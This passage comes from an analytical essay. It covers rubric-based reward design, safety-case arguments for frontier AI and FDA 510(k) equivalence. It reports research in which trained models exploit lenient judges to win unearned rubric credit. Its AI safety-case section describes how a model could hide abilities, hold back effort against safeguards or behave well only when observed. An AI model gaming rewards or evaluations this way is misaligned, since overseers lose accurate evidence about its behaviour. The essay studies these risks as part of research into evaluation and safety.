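ProRubric, the researchers' proposed remedy, has a language model rewrite each bundle as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the whole bundle's credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, extends the idea to the whole rubric, so a confirmed fault cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria.

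ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, but its appropriateness of 36.8 was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. The bundle scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one bundle by doing well on another, and extra material can still raise its score. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) to ProRubric gave a better compromise, with an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5. With the same penalty, the weighted sum lost almost all its gain in coverage and recovered hardly any appropriateness.

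Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a bundle may not be essential. A judge who read the original checklist and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 did just as well, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each bundle. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores than for requiring every criterion to be met. For medical answers, supervised fine-tuning did better than any of these rewards, with about the same coverage as ProRubric and far higher appropriateness, but it lowered the 4B model's score on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points.

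The damage also depends on the subject. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first. Training on the weighted sum lowered this measure by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish. An answer can often meet medical criteria just by mentioning an item, whereas science criteria more often require a derivation. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an extra item left the reward unchanged. The science model could still gain reward by adding correct but unrequested material. Bundling the original science criteria recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5 points.

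### Judges who accept half a criterion

Suppose a criterion requires A and B, and the judge passes a share e of the answers that contain only one of them. An answer with neither scores 0, an answer with one scores e on average, and an answer with both scores 1. Including one part therefore adds e to the average score, and including the other as well adds 1 − e.

With a perfect judge, e is 0 and only the complete answer earns a reward. If e is 1, the criterion becomes "A or B", and the model gains nothing by adding the second part. At e = ½, the average reward is the same as for two separate criteria with half the weight each. A careless judge can thus turn a compound criterion back into a sum, even if the rubric's author kept the parts together so that one couldn't make up for the lack of the other.

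Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On a sample of answers, they compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

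Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The medical rate with the weak judge also rose by about 25 points for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

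Across all four runs, the judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. Language models classified these errors, and the most common type, at 32.9%, was a missing conjunct, where the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In other cases, the judge inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same.

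Both judges had explicit instructions to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so telling a judge to be strict is not enough to prevent these errors. The 32.9% is a share of the errors, not of the compound criteria that the judges assessed, so e can't be calculated from it. As training went on, the model received more wrong credits of every type, in nearly the same proportions, rather than specializing in half-answers.

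### Accurate judges and incomplete rubrics

Better judging reduced these errors but did not make the answers better than the untrained model's. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

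Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Someone writing a rubric can hardly list every way an answer might mislead, even if they can list the facts it should contain.

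*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The paper's method looks for such cases before training starts. One language model writes a poor answer that earns full marks, another revises the rubric to catch the fault, and the cycle repeats.

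*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that missing criteria are the main problem, because changing only how verdicts were combined recovered about a third of the loss. But another of its experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as bundling did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the two repairs work largely independently. The added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a less similar test.

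### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes vacuous credit, a more extreme judging error than accepting half a criterion, in which the judge passes a criterion although the required content is entirely absent. This differs from vacuous satisfaction, where the requirement does hold. In the paper's example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

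To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion during training and had another model delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When the edits removed only generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rate by only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the original passes may have been wrong, leaving little to delete.

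One wrong credit can reverse which answers GRPO reinforces, because GRPO compares each answer's score with the group average. Suppose three answers should score 0.5 and a fourth should score 0.4. The average is 0.475, so training makes the fourth answer less likely. If credit for a requirement it meets only vacuously raises the fourth answer's score to 0.6, the average becomes 0.525, and training makes only that answer more likely, although it is the worst of the four.

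As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on three checks: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. Taking the minimum works like an "and" because a high score on one check can't make up for a low score on another.

The complete method also revises the rubric and its weights during training. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed judge, but other variants of GRPO came within two points of it there. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by only 1.22 and 2.59 points on two other medical benchmarks. Each result also comes from a single training run. The evidence that vacuous credit exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method fixes it.

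### Written policies with several ways to qualify

Companies also give AI agents written policies to apply. The agent often has to check whether a customer's request meets the policy, while the customer acts as the optimizer, looking for a condition that allows a refund. τ²-bench tests agents in this role with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline and shop policies and examined 1,968 attempts by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3.

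The airline's policy has two eligibility rules with "or". A customer may cancel a flight if any one of four conditions holds. An agent may offer compensation only to customers who have silver or gold membership, have travel insurance, or fly business class. In one task, a customer with only regular membership is flying business class, and the flight is late. The customer meets the compensation eligibility rule through the business-class branch, but another clause seems to require a request to change or cancel the booking, which the customer hasn't made. According to the benchmark, the agent should offer nothing.

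GPT-5 offered no compensation in any of its four attempts. Kimi offered it once, after changing the flights. Mistral offered it twice, both times because it accepted the customer's false claim to have gold membership. Mistral treated that branch of the rule as satisfied without checking the evidence, which is a different mistake from reading the rule leniently.

The agents often applied another clause more strictly than the benchmark did. The policy allows a certificate for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In two tasks, the benchmark's answer was to issue the certificate without changing the booking. GPT-5 treated the change as a precondition. Only one of the three agents' 24 attempts succeeded, though several of Kimi's failed because of repeated tool errors.

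The policy also creates alternatives without using the word "or". It forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade to another cabin, so a customer might upgrade first and then change the flight. This resembles the release manual with separate permissions on different pages. In one task, GPT-5 and Mistral treated the change as allowed after the upgrade, while Kimi treated the restriction as still in force.

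Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguities like these. The agents succeeded in 37% of attempts at those tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. The seven tasks show that agents don't all take the lenient reading of a policy, and that one agent may read the same policy differently from one attempt to the next. They can't show how often agents prefer a weak branch, because only one of the tasks depends on an "or" and success means matching one annotator's interpretation. They also provide little evidence about training, since nobody rewarded these agents for leniency during the test.

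The shop's policy had gaps too, but they affected none of its 114 tasks. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. In practice the customer can't, because a modified order loses its "pending" status and the software then rejects further changes. The shop's tools contain 32 checks of this kind, compared with 18 for the airline, whose policy includes a warning that the software does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. But the shop's rules are also much simpler, so Cao could not separate the effect of the checks from that of the simpler rules.

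## Safety cases in which one kind of evidence can replace another

Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and railways write safety cases. In a safety case, they use evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The checker, usually a regulator or an executive, decides whether the argument is good enough, rather than adding up separate verdicts as a rubric does. Several arguments may lead to the same conclusion, and the author often chooses which to present.

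### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a company claims that the software protecting a reactor fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, the occasions when it has to act. The evidence is a test in which the software handled 4,603 demands without failing. The argument connecting the two is that, if the test demands resemble those of a real reactor and are independent of each other, that many demands without a failure gives 99% confidence in the claim. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why the evidence matters or what would undermine it.

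Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw such arguments as diagrams. Its users share patterns, which are outlines of common arguments with blanks to fill in. In a pattern, a solid diamond marks a choice, where the author may support a claim through one or a stated number of several branches. The working group behind the notation added an explicit definition of choice in version 3 (ACWG, 2021). A pattern for reliable software might offer operational testing, a formal proof, or a record of use in similar plants. An author who picks testing can leave the other branches out of the finished case, so a reader can't tell whether the company tried a proof and failed or never tried one.

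Some pieces of evidence are needed together, as the test record above is useless without some reason to think that the test demands were realistic. A test record and a formal proof each give some support alone, so they corroborate each other when the regulator requires both. They become substitutes when the rule for accepting the case is disjunctive, meaning that the company may present either one.

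### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of support "multi-legged". The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to justify its protection software. One relied on the quality of the design process, and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004, revised from their 2003 conference paper) calculate how much confidence a second leg adds. They compare the two-legged argument to a "1-out-of-2" protection system, in which either of two channels can shut down a reactor. Either leg can likewise lead the checker to reject the claim, so acceptance requires both legs, despite the name.

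Suppose a leg leaves a doubt of α even when its assumptions are true, and the assumptions are false with probability p. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. The total doubt is then at most

α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence 81%. Further testing can reduce α but not p, so the doubt never falls below 10% however long the test runs.

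Suppose a second leg has the same α and p, and r is the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. If at least one leg's assumptions are true, Bloomfield and Littlewood credit the pair with only as much confidence as one sound leg would give. The doubt is then at most α(1 − r) + r, so the benefit of the second leg depends entirely on r.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence in the claim |
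|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

The limit of 90% comes from the cautious assumption that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence in the independent case would be 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

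A safety case can give more confidence when its legs use different kinds of evidence. A formal proof that the software contains no faults makes the claim certain if the proof's assumptions are true. If there is a 10% chance that they are false, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The proof and the statistical test together give 98.1% confidence if the proof's assumptions are independent of the test's.

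Independence is hard to believe, though. If engineers discovered that their tests did not resemble real use, they would have reason to suspect that they had also written a faulty specification for the proof, since both mistakes could come from misunderstanding the system. Bloomfield and Littlewood think engineers might deliberately design the legs of an argument to have different weaknesses, but they expect such legs to need more evidence because each could assume less.

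A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults of the kind that caused it. The same test may still support the claim that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, since 6,635 successful demands and one failure give the same 99% confidence as 4,603 successful demands and no failures. A regulator who accepts either the proof or the test result could therefore approve the software just after learning that the proof was wrong.

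### When good results lower confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument that combines a proof with a test. The proof verifies the software against a written specification. The test runs the software and uses an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is right. An expert starts with beliefs about whether the specification and the oracle are correct, and updates them after seeing the results. The model cautiously assumes that software always passes verification against a wrong specification and always passes tests judged by a wrong oracle.

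In one plausible example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. But the gain depends heavily on whether the two sources of doubt coincide. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. After both legs succeed, the doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle is certain to be wrong in those cases.

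They also found cases in which a second successful leg lowers confidence, even though that leg would raise it if presented alone.

| Successful evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Verification only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests only | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Verification and tests | 96.7% | 3.7% |

In this example, the expert is initially almost sure that the specification is correct but thinks that hardly any software is perfect. Software therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing verification if the specification is correct, but it is certain to pass if the specification is wrong. A pass makes perfection much more likely, but it also makes a wrong specification more than 100 times as likely as before. A wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle here, which makes the clean test record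 worthless.

Favorable evidence can lower confidence even when an argument has only one leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run without failures could mean that the software was very good or that the test oracle was missing its failures, and the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs like those in the table, and they take no position on whether such reversals happen in practice. They couldn't find a case in which adding successful tests to a helpful verification lowered confidence, and they conjecture that their model rules this out. The examples still show that nobody can work out the strength of a combined argument from the strengths of its legs alone.

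### Presenting whichever argument works

A company that may choose its argument can try several and present the one that succeeds. If three independent arguments would each wrongly look sound for 10% of unsafe systems, 27.1% of unsafe systems would pass when any one argument is enough, compared with 0.1% when all three are required.

The checker may not notice whether a company chose its argument before or after seeing the results, because the documents look the same. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe, and each of three arguments independently succeeds for 80% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If companies commit to one argument before seeing any results, 3.0% of the accepted systems are unsafe. If they present whichever argument succeeds, 6.4% are.

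Disclosing the failures would change the conclusion much more. If one argument succeeded and the other two failed, the probability that the system is unsafe rises from the checker's initial 20% to 39%, so the checker should be more worried even though one argument succeeded. This calculation assumes that the arguments failed because of something about the system. If a proof is missing only because the company ran out of money for it, its absence is much less informative.

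Dependence between the arguments affects the two rules in opposite ways. Suppose a shared mistake, such as a wrong idea of how people will use the system, sometimes makes all three arguments look sound. Suppose also that the arguments otherwise err independently. In the table, each argument's overall error rate stays at 10% while the frequency of the shared mistake varies.

| Shared mistake, as a share of unsafe systems | At least one argument looks sound | All three look sound |
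|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The stricter rule is much more sensitive to shared mistakes. A shared mistake in only 1% of cases makes that rule's error rate about 11 times as high, but hardly changes the error rate when any one argument is enough.

### Four kinds of argument about AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the same year, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm in question. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system won't cause the harm even though it could.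 A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

These arguments can support one another, but a developer can also fall back from one to the next. When a new model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer can argue instead that the model is controlled or trustworthy. This may be reasonable, since a capable system behind good safeguards can be as safe as an incapable one. But it depends on the evidence for the new argument, and the failure of the old argument is a reason to demand more evidence for the new one.

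The arguments also tend to share the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model could make an inability argument look sound by hiding its abilities, a control argument by holding back its best attempt to get around the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument by behaving well only under observation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats this as a realistic concern. Even the lowest of its three tiers for loss-of-control risk includes models that can recognize an evaluation if prompted and "may subtly underperform when instructed". In Bloomfield and Littlewood's terms, r may be close to p, so several of these arguments together could add much less confidence than their number suggests.

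### Calculating confidence in an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to an inability argument about cyberattacks. The argument's main claim is that deploying the system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. Supporting this claim requires showing both that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

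Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true. They calculated confidence in the fragment both by adding up the doubts about each component and by multiplying the probabilities. Either way, 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying would give only 70% for the fragment. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about future events. A complete safety case would also have many more components.

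They suggest that supporting one claim with several diverse arguments might help. For example, suppose two arguments support each of the seven components, each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a component fails only if both its arguments are wrong. If the errors are independent, confidence in the fragment rises to 98.3%. If both arguments for a component are wrong 2.5% of the time, it reaches only 83.8%. Diverse arguments could make the target achievable, but only if developers can show that the arguments don't share weaknesses.

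A developer can also raise the confidence figure by weakening the claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is below some limit. Confidence in the weaker claim may well be higher for the same system and evidence. A requirement for 95% confidence therefore guarantees little unless it also specifies the claim.

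In the Delphi method, a panel of experts estimates the probability of uncertain events. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, mainly so that other people could reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning. Reproducible estimates may still be wrong, and a panel of similar models may share mistakes that a varied group of people would not.

Bloomfield and Rushby, two of the developers of Assurance 2.0, have warned against relying on a single figure. They argue (2022) that confidence should take account of the support for a claim, the case against it and the doubts that remain. They still use numbers, and their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) presents a new method for calculating probabilistic confidence from the way an argument breaks its claims into smaller ones.

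The negative case is especially useful against selective presentation. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a reason an argument might fail, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company help look for defeaters. Those reviewers could also ask which other arguments the developer tried and why it abandoned them.

### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contend that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In nuclear power or aviation, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas most work on AI safety cases focuses on the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stay in the air during tests. An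 AI developer might similarly change the training data so that a model learns less about weapons.

They also found weaknesses in the arguments themselves. One published case gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries. That record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries use.

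A developer who starts the safety case after testing can also look at all the results and build the argument around the favorable ones. If the developer started the case during design, earlier versions would show which argument they had expected to use.

A developer might reply that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training the way an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade, so developers have to rely more on tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for a related reason: each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. These difficulties explain why developers depend on tests, but they don't make the tests more reliable.

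Another reply is that practice has begun to change. In the same document, OpenAI says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. This partly answers the criticism by moving some of the safety argument from release to training. But OpenAI says only that the documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, so for now developers can substitute a less demanding document.

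Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) wants companies to commit to safety cases at several milestones and to base their safety measures on the results. The two positions are compatible if later cases build on earlier ones, but splitting the work does harm if companies can use a good result at one stage to excuse a gap at another.

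### How developers replace evidence

Company safety policies usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, but do not specify what evidence would show that a model has reached one. Pistillo reports that critics find the thresholds too vague. For instance, reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons means. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic requires an "affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. The case must identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This requirement specifies what the argument must cover, but not what kind of evidence is sufficient.

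Under OpenAI's governance framework, models take tests that approximate dangerous capabilities before deployment. OpenAI also considers attempts by human experts to elicit harmful behaviour, consultations with specialists, and more expensive evaluations by third parties. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. This lets OpenAI discount a bad test, but it also means that no particular kind of evidence is compulsory.

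The framework explicitly allows a substitute for the usual capability test for two kinds of risk. One is harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations. OpenAI considers measures such as post-release monitoring better suited to many of these risks than pre-release tests. Monitoring can show how people actually misuse a model, which laboratory tests can only estimate. But it is weaker evidence for the release decision, because it arrives after that decision and possibly after some of the harm.

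The other case is nuclear weapons, where OpenAI explains that it can't fully study a model's ability to help outside a classified setting because much of the necessary information is classified. It points instead to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. These obstacles are good evidence that most people could not build a weapon even with a model's help. They are much weaker evidence about how far a model would help a group that already had the material.

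A benchmark can also become too easy to be useful. It is saturated when models score close to the maximum whether or not they have reached the dangerous level. Under OpenAI's framework, a low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. A developer with a saturated benchmark needs other evidence, and could ask staff who use the model every day whether it could do the dangerous task.

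Such a survey can be better evidence than a saturated benchmark but weaker than the same benchmark was before it saturated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold. Before it saturated, the benchmark cleared 90% of models below the threshold and 10% of those above it, so clearing a model reduced that chance to 2.7%. Suppose the survey also clears 90% of models below the threshold but 30% of those above it, since employees may want the model released and may share the same impressions of it. A reassuring survey then reduces the chance to 7.7%, while the saturated benchmark leaves it at 20%.

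The comparison is less favorable if models saturated the benchmark because they had become much more capable. If the chance that a model is over the threshold has risen to 50%, a reassuring survey lowers it to 25%. The developer may have good reasons to drop the old test and still have weaker evidence about a more dangerous model.

Discretion over evidence can also lead to stricter decisions. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. This classification required stronger safeguards. A developer that wanted only the easiest route to release would have had little reason to gather more evidence.

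OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. If developers did this consistently, extra kinds of evidence would make the requirement stricter, because any one worrying result would be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. However, the framework describes this caution as something OpenAI has done, not as a fixed rule.

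OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are environments isolated from other systems. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Public release requires protection against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. Evidence that a sandbox works can't replace evidence about public release, because a released model is no longer in the sandbox. Within a stage, a company might still rely on its monitoring to make up for a worse result on an alignment test, but this is safe only if the monitoring would catch the behaviour that the test suggests.

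## Equivalence clauses and the choice of certifier in regulation

Developers who replace one kind of safety evidence with another often do so under policies they wrote themselves. Laws give companies similar freedom through equivalence clauses, which allow a substitute if someone judges it equivalent to the stated requirement. Some laws also let a company choose its certifier, the outside body that decides whether a product meets the requirement.

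### Why regulators accept equivalents

A regulator who prescribes a method can't foresee every good solution. Suppose a rule requires companies to filter suspicious e-mails so that staff don't hand their passwords to impostors. A company that gives its staff physical security keys may be better protected, but it must still pay for the filter. An equivalence clause would let it use the keys instead. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with EU law, includes such clauses. Under one of its recitals, more efficient alternatives deserve recognition if developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes".

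Whether a substitute counts as equivalent depends partly on what it is compared with. A regulator could compare the keys with the filter, with the filter's objective (fewer stolen passwords), or with another substitute it accepted last year. The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a trial of the keys is too small to show whether they are better or worse than the filter, the company fails if it has to prove equivalence but passes if the regulator has to prove that the keys are worse. The regulator, a certifier the company pays, or the company itself may judge whether the keys are equivalent.

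### Substantial equivalence to an earlier device

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

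1. The manufacturer picks a predicate. This can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law, or a later one that the FDA cleared through the same route.
2. The manufacturer shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. It then shows that the two devices have the same technological characteristics. If they differ, it must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
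4. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer may sell the device, and other manufacturers may use it as a predicate. If not, the device usually needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The route is stricter than self-certification because a public agency is the judge and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Its weakness is that a device has to be equivalent to only one predicate, so the requirement has a branch for every eligible device and the manufacturer picks the branch. In a statement from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013), the cardiologist Rita Redberg called the route a loophole and warned that many devices were on sale without clinical data on safety and effectiveness.

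The starting date had a practical purpose. Many devices were already on sale in 1976, and requiring clinical trials only for new devices would have protected the older ones from competition. But proof that a new device is as safe as an old one is little evidence of its safety if nobody knows how safe the old one is.

### Losses along a chain of predicates

Since a cleared device can be the predicate for the next one, a new device may be many steps away from the device that started the chain. Exact equality passes along such a chain without loss, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Approximate equality doesn't. If each device may perform worse than its predicate by a fraction t, and the first device performs at level v₀, the comparisons guarantee only that after n steps

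vₙ ≥ v₀(1 − t)ⁿ

If each device may perform 2% worse than the one before it, the fifteenth device after the original may have only 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of the original's performance. After 35 steps, the figure is less than half. If the regulator compared every device with the original instead, the fifteenth would have to reach 98% of the original's performance.

The 2% is an illustration, since the law contains no such figure, and 74% is a lower limit, not a forecast. A chain reaches it only if every manufacturer uses the full allowance, perhaps because a cheaper material always performs slightly worse. If each device were as likely to be 2% better than its predicate as 2% worse, average performance would stay the same, and about 70% of chains would end within 7% of where they started. Performance could also rise steadily if manufacturers competed on quality.

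The formula also treats performance as a single number. A real device has many properties, and changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a hip implant might work well with a slightly larger ball or a slightly shallower socket, but wear badly with both changes.

### The ancestry of a metal hip

Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, have had to be replaced up to four times as often as the standard kind, in which the ball turns against plastic. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such implant, the ASR, back through its predicates, the earlier devices to which manufacturers had claimed equivalence, and finds 95 of them. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, so a single device could have several predicates, each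 with several of its own.

Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many of the devices that serve as predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor clinical results. A predicate's failure did not automatically cancel the clearances that relied on it.

The ASR's problems became visible in Australia's joint registry, which records how hip replacements perform. After nine months, the ASR had a high revision rate (the rate at which patients need a further operation) compared with all other conventional total hip implants, and the rate later became much worse. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, argue that a clinical trial might have revealed this. They also wanted the United States to have a joint registry.

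The ASR case is good evidence that an implant can pass a test of equivalence without anyone having shown that it is safe. It is weaker evidence of gradual drift, because one bad design decision at the last step could have produced the same failure. The number of earlier devices in its chain of equivalence claims doesn't measure how much performance was lost at each step.

The route was open even to devices that the FDA considered high-risk. In a clearance letter to a manufacturer, the FDA (2004) found another metal-on-metal hip substantially equivalent to its predicates and listed it in Class III, the highest-risk class. Devices in that class normally need premarket approval, but some types dating from before 1976 could use 510(k) until the FDA called for premarket approval applications. It did so for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, which removed the easier branch.

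### Recalls, and the case for the route

Recall figures for hip implants in general are less alarming. Of 2,118 hip devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 1976 to 2020, manufacturers recalled 246, or 11.6%. Only 34 devices, or 1.6% of the total, had a recall related to the implant's design, which is what the comparison with a predicate is supposed to check. A stricter comparison would probably not have prevented most of the other recalls. But one device in this group had 242 descendants, so a design flaw in a popular predicate could spread to many later devices before anyone noticed it.

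In 2011, Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen published a study of 113 recalls, covering medical devices of all kinds, that the FDA thought could involve serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices through 510(k) and had given 21 premarket approval. The 510(k) route therefore isn't limited to devices that can do little harm. These counts don't show that a 510(k) device is more dangerous than an approved one, because far more devices take the 510(k) route.

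Defenders of the route point out that devices often improve through small changes. A manufacturer might change a catheter's coating one year and its tip the next, and a full clinical trial of each version could delay a useful change or cost more than the change is worth. The FDA can also ask for clinical data as part of a 510(k) review. This defence is convincing when a manufacturer makes a small change to a device with a long, good record, because most of that record is also evidence about the new version. It is much less convincing when the predicate has no record or a bad one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that equivalence to a predicate generally can't establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing the route. But it did not suggest that devices already on sale were unsafe.

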